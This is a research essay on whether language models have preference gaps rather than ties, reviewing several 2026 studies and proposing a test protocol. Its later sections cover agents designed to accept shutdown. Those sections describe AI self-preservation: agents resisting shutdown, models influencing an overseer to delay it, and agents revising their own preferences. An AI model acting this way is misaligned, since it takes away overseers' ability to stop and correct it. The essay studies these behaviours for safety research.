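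Mazeika and colleagues report accuracy over all held-out pairs, after rounding each pair's percentage to a single preferred outcome. Rounding a nearly even split gives an arbitrary winner whether the options are tied or unranked, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's 8% error comes from gaps in its preferences.

The researchers also trained simple programs called linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on the smallest model reported, and approached the accuracy of the fitted utilities on larger ones. This suggests that the larger models represent something like the value of an outcome. But the researchers trained the probes to give each outcome a mean and a variance, so the results always rank or tie any two outcomes. The probes could not reveal a pair that the model neither ranks nor treats as tied, even if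 there were one.

### Always answering "A"

When models were not confident, they often gave the same letter whichever order the options came in. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is a learned way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. They average over both orders, which turns a constant "A" into an even split, and they found that this made the utility model fit much better.

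In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When they raised the money to $10,000, it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always took the car. This is a small-improvement test, but the changes were so large that they could have produced a consistent choice whether GPT-4o started with a gap or a tie. An offer of $3,100 would have been more informative, since GPT-4o might have kept answering "A" if it had a gap.

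The better fit shows that averaging removes a distortion caused by the order of the options. It doesn't show that the model's preferences are complete, because the average is 50% both when the model is indifferent between two options and when it has a gap, meaning it neither prefers one nor is indifferent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested smaller differences between outcomes. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, changing one property at a time. After checking the results, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They then had 16 configurations of various models choose between every step and each of 30 other outcomes, ten times in each order.

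When the models chose between two steps of the same ladder, they took the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A small-improvement test needs this control. But when the choice was against the other outcomes, the models often chose an outcome less after it was improved. A model chose the outcome at least as often after every improvement in only 59.5% of cases, ranging from 10.1% for a model without conversational training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are.

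Their score doesn't measure how many of the failures come from gaps, because it also depends on how an agent chooses when it has a gap. Suppose an agent has a gap between some outcome and every step of a ladder. If it always answers "A", its answers will split exactly evenly at each step and it will pass. If it tosses a coin, the split of its 20 answers will vary by chance from step to step, and it will pass only about 0.2% of the time. The shape of the results would be more useful, because a long flat stretch near 50% suggests a gap, while an indifferent agent should switch as soon as the outcome improves.

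The researchers note that the models' answers were mostly decisive, with few even splits. But the researchers had set the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. At that setting, a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, even if another answer is almost as probable. Repeating a prompt ten times therefore reveals little more than asking it once.

Some reversals were probably mistakes. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before it answered raised its score from 41.3% to 58.6%, and its two smaller versions improved even more. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

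### Completeness as staying on the menu

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use "completeness" in a quite different sense. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The completeness index is the probability that the next token is one of the labels on the menu, such as "A" or "B".

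Eight of the twelve models scored above 0.99. The larger of the two Llama 3.1 models scored lowest, at 0.758, with about a quarter of the probability on other tokens. Some of that may have been on formatting characters, such as an asterisk before the letter.

This index measures whether the model picks something from the menu. That is the second premise of the argument that an agent who always chooses has complete preferences, not its conclusion, completeness. Buchanan and Foster describe the condition as menu adherence and point out that blocking every token that isn't on the menu would make a model satisfy it exactly. A programmer can therefore make any model "complete" by this index without changing how it compares the options.

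The models had little opportunity to answer that they couldn't compare the portfolios. The prompt included an instruction to reply with a letter only and ended with the words "I choose Option". For the models with publicly available weights, the researchers inserted those words at the start of the model's own reply.

Their other tests would not have detected a gap either. Every model favoured portfolios with both a higher return and a lower risk, as the two-score agent would if its scores were return and safety. In another test, the researchers gradually changed a portfolio from one the model liked less than a reference portfolio to one it liked more, and checked that its preference reversed at some point. An agent that was undecided over a wide range in between would also pass this test.

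The strongest evidence against gaps comes from the researchers' estimates of risk aversion. They used menus where neither portfolio had both the higher expected return and the lower risk, and fitted a formula that subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return. For the seven models whose internal scores they could read, this formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly a model favoured one portfolio. A summing agent would behave this way, but a two-score agent that settled gaps by tossing a coin would not. A two-score agent could still produce the same pattern if it always settled gaps with the same formula. The fit was weaker for the other five models, but it was also measured differently.

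Buchanan and Foster also offered the twelve models two identical portfolios, and nine of the models almost always chose the same letter. So a model may well answer by position when two options are certain to be equally good, but this doesn't show that a model regards the options as equally good whenever it answers by position.

Researchers disagree about how to classify this behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues treat a constant "A" as indifference, while Buchanan and Foster treat it as a position bias that leaves completeness intact. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on the axioms of expected utility theory, counts undecided or order-dependent answers as violations of completeness. The "completeness" scores from these three studies measure different things, namely decisiveness, compliance with a format, and stability under reordering.

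### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

A direct way to look for gaps is to let the model say that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models two extra answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends", in a study of whether the values that models endorse match the values they act on. It measured stated preferences by asking each model to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract. It measured revealed preferences by asking each model to choose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, where the two actions served different values.

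When models compared values in the abstract and had the extra answers available, they chose one of those answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The rates varied even more in the dilemmas. Llama models mostly still chose an action, while some small Mistral models almost never did. A forced choice would have recorded a preference in every case.

The extra answers also changed how well the two rankings of values agreed:

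| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models |
| Extra answers allowed | Forced | Much higher |
| Extra answers allowed | Extra answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed the extra answers for stated preferences only. They ranked values by the decisive answers alone, so this change removed the comparisons in which the model chose one of the extra answers. The forced answers to those comparisons seem to have been poor predictors of what the model would do in a dilemma.

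If a model answers "Depends" to nearly every dilemma, few decisive answers remain, and a ranking based on them is mostly noise. The collapse in the last row therefore doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values.

Nor does the high rate of neutral answers show that most of these models' preferences are incomplete. "Equal Preference" reports a tie, which is compatible with completeness. "Depends" may report a gap, but it is also a sensible reply to a vague question. Someone could have a complete ranking of specific situations and still say that whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the situation. This explanation is less convincing for the dilemmas, which describe a specific situation. Even there, developers may have trained a model to avoid taking sides, and a neutral answer costs it nothing. (In experiments on people, too, the number who report indecision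 depends heavily on what it costs them.)

Researchers could test how a model uses answers such as "Depends" by including pairs in which one option is obviously better. If a model answers "Depends" when choosing between a flat and an otherwise identical one in a better location, that answer does not indicate a gap in its preferences.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, still used forced choices but did not assume that a model has only one ranking. They gave seven models every pair within each of four sets of 50 items. In two sets, which had correct answers, the models compared the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In the other two, they judged which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers varied the wording, order and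 labels to keep these from distorting the results.

They first tested whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the answers. If every item's noise follows the same distribution, choices should satisfy strong transitivity, so an agent that chooses a over b half the time should choose a+ over b at least as often as it chooses a+ over a. Nearly all the models violated this condition by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

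The two-score agent that tosses a coin would also fail this test, so the result is what one would expect if the models had gaps in their preferences. The result doesn't rule out *Utility Engineering*'s approach, because a Thurstonian model that gives each outcome its own variance can also break strong transitivity. Cycles are a bigger problem for that approach, because no set of average utilities can produce them. One model usually chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

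Chawla and colleagues explain these patterns with a mixture of rankings, in which the model draws one of several rankings for each choice and follows it with some noise. They also allow for random answers, because models often refuse to choose in hard moral cases or say that they are picking randomly. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to almost 5. One Gemma 4 model needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. The mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did.

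These rankings need not represent different values. Explaining the answers that OLMo 3, a small model, gave about city populations took almost five rankings, although only one order is correct. Those rankings are more likely to reflect different mistakes or rules of thumb. The researchers' checks also show that their method becomes less reliable when there are five rankings.

A model can switch between complete rankings without having a preference gap. Suppose it ranks flats by location on half of all occasions and by size on the other half. Like the tenant whose tastes changed from day to day, it has a complete ranking whenever it chooses, yet it makes each choice as often as the coin-tossing two-score agent does.

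We could say that the model as a whole prefers one option to another only if all its rankings place that option higher. The model would then have the same incomplete preferences as the two-score agent. But we would be deciding how to combine the rankings, just as the parent decides to follow the children only when they are unanimous. Using a majority vote or an average on the same data would give different preferences.

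Asking several questions in quick succession would distinguish the tenant from someone tossing a coin. This works less well in a conversation with a language model, because its earlier answers remain in its context and may lead it to give consistent ones. Agreement within a conversation is therefore weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it would be for a person who couldn't look back at earlier answers.

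### Gaps in other people's preferences

Models may also be bad at recognising when a comparison has no answer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models descriptions of other agents' preferences and asked questions about them. Some of the questions could not be answered from the descriptions. For example, a description might leave two options unranked because no chain of preferences connected them.

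The models did much worse on questions without an answer, and in several settings they almost never said that the answer was undetermined. In one task they compared bundles of items, knowing only how an agent ranked the individual items. If neither bundle was better item by item, that ranking didn't settle which one the agent preferred. All four models nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when that was the bundle's only item and the other bundle had 20. They said this was an assumption in only a few responses.

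This rule is like the two-score agent's habit of taking the better location whenever the scores conflict. It produces an answer wherever the model's preferences have a gap, and someone who read only that answer would not know about the gap.

The models recognised undetermined questions more often when the researchers offered "not enough information" as one of several answers. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 then also chose it for some questions about partial rankings that did have a definite answer. When that choice wasn't offered, GPT-5.2 and an open-weight model made the opposite mistake from the other models on the partial-ranking questions. They tended to stop searching too early and call two options unranked when a longer chain of comparisons connected them.

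These experiments test how models reason about preferences described to them, not what the models themselves prefer. A model could reason well about described preferences and still have no stable answers about its own. The experiments do give a reason to be careful with abstention options, since a model may fail to choose "can't decide" when it applies, or choose it merely because it is offered.

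### Training models to satisfy the axioms

Some researchers want to train models to be more coherent, as well as measure their coherence. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes generating artificial choice problems, collecting a model's answers and penalising it for violating the axioms of rational choice. This requires no human judgements about which answers are good. Several theorems in economics show that choices satisfy certain axioms exactly when some utility function, or some set of probabilities, would explain them, so if the penalty falls to zero, the answers fit a single well-defined objective.

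One of his penalties applies to shopping decisions. It is zero when no chain of purchases reveals a bundle to be better than another and also worse. To see how this treats gaps, suppose an agent prefers one bundle of rice and beans to another only if it contains at least as much of both and more of one. It has $12 to spend each week:

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | The agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
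| Week 1 | $1 per kilo | $2 per kilo | 6 kilos of beans |
| Week 2 | $2 per kilo | $1 per kilo | 6 kilos of rice |

Neither purchase goes against the agent's preferences, because no bundle it could afford that week had more of one good and at least as much of the other as the bundle it bought. But each week it could have bought the other week's bundle for $6, so its purchases imply that it prefers each bundle to the other. The penalty is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

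Whether this is harmless depends on what happens to the food. If one household eats it all, the agent has made a mistake, because it bought each good when that good was expensive. The same $24 could have bought 12 kilos of each instead of 6. If the agent was advising two households, each got a bundle that was as reasonable as any other, and neither lost anything. The penalty is the same in both cases. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, which would help keep different customers apart, but the same role could still cover several customers.

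An agent can have gaps in its preferences without being penalized. If the agent had bought 4 kilos of each good in both weeks, it would have scored zero and still had no view about how much rice is worth a kilo of beans. Training would therefore reward a model for settling its gaps consistently, even if it had no reason to settle them that way. Andrews acknowledges that coherence doesn't determine which objective a model ends up with, and that a coherent objective could be terrible.

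Such training would also make gaps harder to find, because a model that learned to follow a single completion would pass every test based on forced choices. This would be a particular problem for developers who want gaps in their agents' preferences for safety reasons.

Andrews suggests weaker standards where the usual axioms seem too strict, such as theories that allow people to avoid unknown odds, but those theories still assume complete preferences. A penalty that tolerated gaps in preferences would have to check whether the model's answers fit some incomplete ranking. That check can be computationally hard, as Cajueiro and Ribeiro showed for records of human choices. It would be simpler to penalise a model only when it ends up with an option that is worse by standards we already know it accepts, whether through a single choice or a series of its own trades.

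Developers may already be imposing completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare answers to train a model usually have to pick the better one and can't call them incomparable. It argues that this can make a fully rational person look less than rational. For instance, someone with the two-score agent's preferences would give contradictory labels even if she never made a mistake.

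### A protocol for one pair

A researcher can look for a gap by combining order swaps, small improvements and extra answers. Suppose we want to know whether a model is indifferent between $3,000 and a particular used car. We need four options:

- a is $3,000, and a+ is $3,100.
- b is the car, and b+ is the same car with new tyres.

The description of the car should include its make, age and condition, so that the answer doesn't depend on details we left out. We ask each question in a new conversation, 20 times for each order of the options. We vary the wording and use a temperature above zero, since otherwise the repetitions would add little.

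1. *Calibrate.* Offer two identical sums of money, then $3,000 against $1,000. The first question shows how the model responds to a certain tie. The second shows whether it follows the format and prefers more money.
2. *Compare a with b.* If the model nearly always takes the same one in both orders, change the amount of money until its answers are mixed or depend on the order. Use this amount as a from now on, and make a+ slightly more.
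3. *Check the improvements.* Offer a+ against a, and b+ against b. If the model doesn't take the improved option at least 95% of the time, choose a different improvement.
4. *Improve each side in turn.* Offer a+ against b, and b+ against a.
5. *Change the size of the improvements.* Repeat the fourth step with smaller and larger improvements, to find how much it takes to settle the choice.
6. *Add extra answers.* Repeat the first four steps, but also allow "they are equally good", "neither is better, but they are not equally good" and "it depends on facts not given".

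Suppose the model answers "A" all 40 times in the second step, taking the money 20 times and the car 20 times. If it is indifferent and detects the extra $100, it should take a+ over b in all 40 trials of the fourth step. If it has a gap and chooses by position, it will keep answering "A", and the split will stay at 20 each. An even split could come from position or from random answers, and averaging the two orders would hide which, so we should record the results for each order separately.

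Once the improvements have passed the third step, we can read the forced choices as follows:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| a and b split evenly, a+ beats b, and b+ beats a | Indifference, or a very narrow gap | Smaller improvements |
| a and b split evenly, and neither improvement settles the choice | A gap, or a mixture of complete rankings | Larger improvements, and several questions in one conversation |
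| a and b split evenly, and only one improvement settles the choice | A slight preference, a difference too small to notice, or a narrow gap | Different improvements on both sides |
| The choice switches sharply from car to money at some amount, with no mixed answers | A complete ranking, or a gap that the model always settles in the same way | The extra answers |
| The model takes a+ over b less often than it takes a over b | A mistake, or a misunderstanding of the improvement | New wording, and time to reason |

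The second row shows the pattern we are looking for, but a mixture of rankings can also produce it. Giving the model a role, such as a buyer who is short of cash, may make its answers consistent. That would not show that it had a complete ranking before, because the role may have supplied the missing preference.

The extra answers help only if the model uses them properly. It should call identical sums equally good and still prefer $3,000 to $1,000. If it passes both checks, answers that the money and the car are not equally good but neither is better, and makes forced choices that fit the second row, two kinds of evidence point to a gap. If it calls both a and a+ equally as good as b, but chooses a+ over a, it is probably using "equally good" for any pair without a clear winner, and we should rely more on the forced choices. If it answers that the comparison depends on missing facts, we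 should supply them and ask again before drawing a conclusion.

In the fourth row, only the extra answers could reveal a gap. A model might say that it can't compare the money with the car, but take the car in every forced choice. We would then have to decide how far to trust its reports. For instance, we could check whether it still says this when the question is reworded, and whether it ever says the same about pairs with an obvious answer.

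The first four steps take 280 answers with forced choices and another 280 with the extra answer options, compared with 20 per pair in *Utility Engineering*. For a large set of outcomes, a researcher could reasonably begin with ordinary forced choices and use the full protocol on pairs where the answers were mixed or depended on the order. The researcher should also include a random sample of the decisive pairs, because a model with a fixed habit may have its gaps there.

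## Testing AI agents designed to have preference gaps

Some AI safety researchers want to build agents that have preference gaps on purpose. They worry that an agent with goals of its own will resist shutdown, because it can achieve more if it keeps running. Thornley's 2024 online essay *The Shutdown Problem* proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run, while still caring about what they do in the meantime. The proposal requires this lack of preference to be a gap rather than a tie, so developers must be able to tell which they have produced.

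### Why a tie is not enough

Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one. If either becomes slightly better, the agent will prefer it, and may resist shutdown to get the long run or try to get itself shut down to get the short one. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) cites two theorems which imply that agents with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when shutdown happens.

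He therefore wants agents to satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, where a trajectory is a whole run up to shutdown. An agent that collects coins might prefer a long run with two coins to a long run with one, but have no preference between either of them and a short run with one coin. The two-score agent has the same pattern of preferences over a+, a and b. But a big enough improvement to a would make the two-score agent prefer it to b, whereas no improvement to a long run should make a POST agent prefer it to a short one.

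If preferences were complete by definition, no agent could have preference gaps. Developers could still build the same machine, but they would have to say that it was indifferent between runs of different lengths and had intransitive preferences. Someone who thought that rational agents have transitive preferences might then see the safety feature as a defect.

### Preference as reliable choice

Thornley defines preference by behaviour rather than relying on the evaluative reading to avoid this. On his definition, an agent prefers x to y if it would always choose x over y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He uses "preference" as shorthand for what the agent does, which is what matters for shutdown, and says he isn't claiming that preference in the ordinary sense is only behaviour.

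This choice-based definition allows preference gaps because an agent can be willing to take an option without weakly preferring it. Choosing randomly between two options shows only that the agent has no strict preference between them. Thornley then uses the small-improvement test to distinguish ties from gaps.

The definition has some odd results. A two-score agent that always takes the better location counts as preferring a to b, despite its preference gap. This is reasonable for safety purposes, since an agent that always picked the longer run out of habit might also resist shutdown out of habit. An agent that wants x but occasionally picks something else by mistake also counts as having no preference.

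Other authors say that an agent lacks a preference between two options when it sticks with whichever it already has. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reject that definition partly because in some choices the agent has neither option to begin with. They also argue that someone who chooses A 70% of the time can't prefer A, since she would be deliberately choosing the worse option the other 30% of the time. That overlooks noise, but their main reason is practical, because their argument about shutdown depends on random choice.

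### From random choice to accepting shutdown

An agent that chose at random between resisting and accepting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley's answer is that, outside training, no action fixes when shutdown will happen. Resisting only changes the probabilities. Here is his example of a misaligned agent that wants paperclips:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
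|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Resisting leaves an agent with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, and only makes late shutdown more likely. But Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, if you are happy to let a wheel choose your ice cream, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. He calls an agent *neutral* if it never gives anything up to change when shutdown happens.

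The bribery argument applies to ties as well as gaps. But a tie between a short run and a long one disappears as soon as either improves, and the agent then has a reason to pay. If the agent has a preference gap between the two runs instead, no improvement to either gives it that reason.

With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a rule for cases where one action is better if shutdown comes early and another if it comes late. The agent adds up the utility it expects for each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely those times are. Suppose it can make $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Adding the results for early and late shutdown, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

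This makes it a kind of summing agent. Thornley points out that its preferences are then complete over all the options it will face in deployment, provided that each action leaves some chance of every shutdown time. Someone who watched only a deployed agent would therefore find no preference gap. A tester can find one only by offering options that fix the time of shutdown.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes neutrality as removing one source of resistance, the hope of gaining something by running longer. An agent could still interfere with shutdown by accident, for instance by building a paperclip factory on top of its off switch. Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent steals $2 instead of earning $1, although the theft will almost certainly get it shut down before it can make another $100. It does so because stealing brings in a dollar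 more for each possible shutdown time. Thornley replies that such an agent will at least let us shut it down and retrain it.

### A reward for varying the choice

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train such agents. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and one square holds a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times in a row, and for each coin it gets

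reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the coin's value and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. i is the current run's number in the series, n is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent's first run is long. The multiplier for the second run is about 0.95 if that run is also long and about 1.05 if it is short. After two long runs, the multiplier for the third is 0.90 if it is long and 1.11 if it is short. Repeating a length therefore lowers the reward, but the agent can't simply alternate because it can't see or remember its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

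They measure how varied the agent's choices are by their *entropy*. With two lengths, this is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it splits evenly. Uneven splits can still score well above 0, with 79 to 21 scoring about 0.75 and 89 to 11 scoring 0.5. They also measure usefulness, the share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects.

Cullen and colleagues later used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on many grids, then tested them on new ones. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such choices. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tasks such as writing a policy memo, where the model can ask for more time. The last two rows compare each model with the same model before this training, while the other rows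 compare agents with those trained on an ordinary reward.

| Agent | Entropy, comparison | Entropy, new reward | Usefulness, comparison | Usefulness, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, one grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
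| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The reward clearly makes the agents vary their choices, with little loss of usefulness. By Thornley's definition, the trained agents have no strict preference between the best short run and the best long run.

### Does varied choice show a gap?

It doesn't by itself, since an indifferent agent may choose at random too. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and explain which choices would settle it. A single agent would have to do three things:

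- choose at random between a short run with a coin worth 1 and a long run with a coin worth 1
- always take a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1
- still choose at random between the short run and the improved long run.

Their agents made all three of these choices, but no single agent did, because each agent was trained on only one grid and the first choice came up in a different grid from the other two. The researchers expected that a single agent trained on several grids would show the whole pattern.

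The experiment with Llama-3.2-3B comes closer to testing small improvements, although Cullen and colleagues don't present it that way. One model answered 1,000 questions in which the short run offered a coin worth 30 to 50 and the long run offered a larger one, worth up to 55. It chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times. Whenever it chose the long run, it took the larger coin even though it could have taken the smaller one, so it noticed the difference.

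The average entropy is more informative than the totals. No question can score above 1, so with an average of 0.966, at most 7% of the questions scored below 0.5. The model therefore mixed its answers on nearly all of them, whether the long run's coin was slightly larger or much larger. Indifference between the runs cannot explain this if the agent's preferences are transitive, because at most one value of the long run's coin could produce a tie with any given short run.

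This is fairly good but incomplete evidence for a gap. The long run always had the larger coin, so we don't know whether the model would keep mixing if the short run were better. The researchers also give no breakdown by coin value, and the main results of the later version don't include a test that improves one option while holding everything else fixed.

The training reward suggests another explanation for the mixing, because dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run equal credit. A model that had learned to value this credit could have complete preferences and regard the two runs as tied. A larger coin would not break the tie, since the best run of each length would still earn full credit. To check, a tester could start an agent partway through a grid, after it has missed a coin on the long route, so that it can earn full credit for a short run but at most 80% for a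 long one. An agent that cared about credit would always choose the short run, while a POST agent would still mix.

Thornley and colleagues tried leaving out the division by m. They varied one coin's value while keeping the other at 1, and the entropy stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. This shows the method doesn't need exactly equal rewards. But they trained new agents for each value, so no agent's own options improved.

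A mixture of complete rankings could also explain the results, as it could in the studies of language models' preferences. Suppose a model ranks every long run above every short one half the time, and does the reverse the other half. Its choices between lengths would look just like a POST agent's. But if it could delay shutdown by giving something up, it would do so about half the time, whereas a neutral agent never would.

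### Paying to delay shutdown

Cullen and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama-3.2-3B, giving it 100 questions in which it could influence a human overseer to make a late shutdown more likely. Doing so raised the expected number of coins overall but lowered the number it would collect given each shutdown time. The model trained on the ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, and the model trained for varied choice did so 47% of the time. That is an improvement, but with two options, we would also expect 47% from a mixture of rankings or from a model that had merely learned to answer at random.

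The larger models give better evidence. In one question, a model is drafting a mayor's speech and has a 40% chance of a late shutdown. It can raise that chance to 70%, but the speech will then score one point less whether shutdown comes early or late. The expected score would still rise from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised expected score would raise the chance.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Questions where paying was the likelier answer, before and after |
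|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

These probabilities are well below one half, which is evidence against both random answering and an even mixture of rankings. But they are also well above zero. By Thornley's definition, a model that pays 30% of the time has no preference between paying and not paying, so it isn't yet neutral.

A developer could make Qwen3-8B almost never pay by always using its most probable answer. But the model would then give the same answer every time it faced a given choice between lengths, so by the same definition it would have strict preferences about when to shut down. Whether the model has a preference gap therefore depends partly on how the developer samples its answers.

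The researchers also ran control questions. Qwen3-8B tended to change the shutdown time when this improved its score for every shutdown time, and split almost evenly between changing it and leaving it alone when the change had no downside. Both results are consistent with a preference gap. Llama-3.1-8B tended not to change the shutdown time even when doing so would have improved its work. It may have learned an ordinary preference for leaving shutdown alone, which would be safe in these cases but wouldn't require a gap.

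Testers could take a further control from Thornley's proposal, which requires some real ties. He would make the agent indifferent between two lotteries to set the relative value of a dollar earned in a short run and a dollar earned in a long one. Both lotteries give an even chance of a short or a long run, but one pays $1 only if the run is short, and the other pays $1 only if it is long. Developers would first train the agent to choose between the lotteries at random, and then train it to choose whichever one they had improved, for example by raising $1 to $2. A tester could then compare how the agent responds to the same improvement in a known tie and in a supposed gap.

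*ShutdownMod* (2026), which Thornley also worked on, tests compliance more directly. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work, gives the agent a way to verify who sent the request, and checks whether the agent stops. This is closer to what developers ultimately care about, but an agent could pass because it prefers to obey, so the test can't show whether the agent has preference gaps.

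### Would the agent keep its gaps?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that even if training produces gaps, the agent may have a reason to get rid of them. They imagine two people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Each vetoes some swaps that the other wants. They can both do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

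The two-score agent is in the same position if it moves only to flats that are better on both scores. Suppose that half the time it starts in a and is offered b, and half the time it starts in b and is offered a+. If it refuses both offers, it ends up in a or b, each half the time. If it commits itself to accepting both, it ends up in b or a+, each half the time. Accepting both is an improvement by its own standards, because it lives in b just as often and in a+ instead of a.

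If offers of a+ are twice as common as offers of b, the agent can commit to accepting every offer of b and randomise its commitment about a+, with a 50% chance of accepting. Wentworth and Lorell use such lotteries to show that an agent can gain whenever a third option exposes a gap in its preferences. They conclude that such an agent will tend to commit itself to more complete preferences until it acts like a utility maximiser.

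After the commitment in the first example, the agent would swap a for b and b for a+, but never the reverse. To an observer, it would look like an agent that ranks a+ above b and b above a. The small-improvement test would stop at its first step, because the agent would no longer swap a and b in both directions. If many copies of an agent each drew their own commitments, choices would vary between copies even though each copy was consistent, so a tester should question the same copy repeatedly.

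A commitment like this could be dangerous for shutdown. If b is a short run and a and a+ are long ones, the agent now ranks the better long run above the short one and may give something up to get it. Even a neutral agent prefers the result, because the commitment leaves its short runs unchanged and improves its long ones.

Wentworth and Lorell mention several weaknesses in their argument. It assumes that the agent ignores the future when it trades but plans ahead when it makes the commitment, and that it knows roughly which offers will come. They add that this combination makes sense if a designer or a training process shapes the preferences beforehand, which is how developers make AI agents.

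*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal reply by Sami Petersen, denies that gaps force an agent into strategies that are worse by its own standards. Thornley similarly argues that an agent can make a plan and stick to it without changing its preferences. The two-score agent could plan to accept both offers and still have no view about whether b is better than a. Its trades would look the same as those of an agent that had completed its preferences, but a single choice between a and b, with no current flat and no later offers, could reveal the difference. The agent with completed preferences would always take b, while the one only following a plan might take either.

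Thornley concedes that neutral agents face another pressure to change. They violate Independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries, and this can also expose them to losing trades. He expects that modifying its own preferences would be difficult and resource-intensive for an agent, and that it would use the method requiring the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. Developers could also keep offering the agent choices between fixed lengths after training. If it began choosing the same length every time, it would no longer meet Thornley's condition, whether it had changed its preferences or only adopted a plan.
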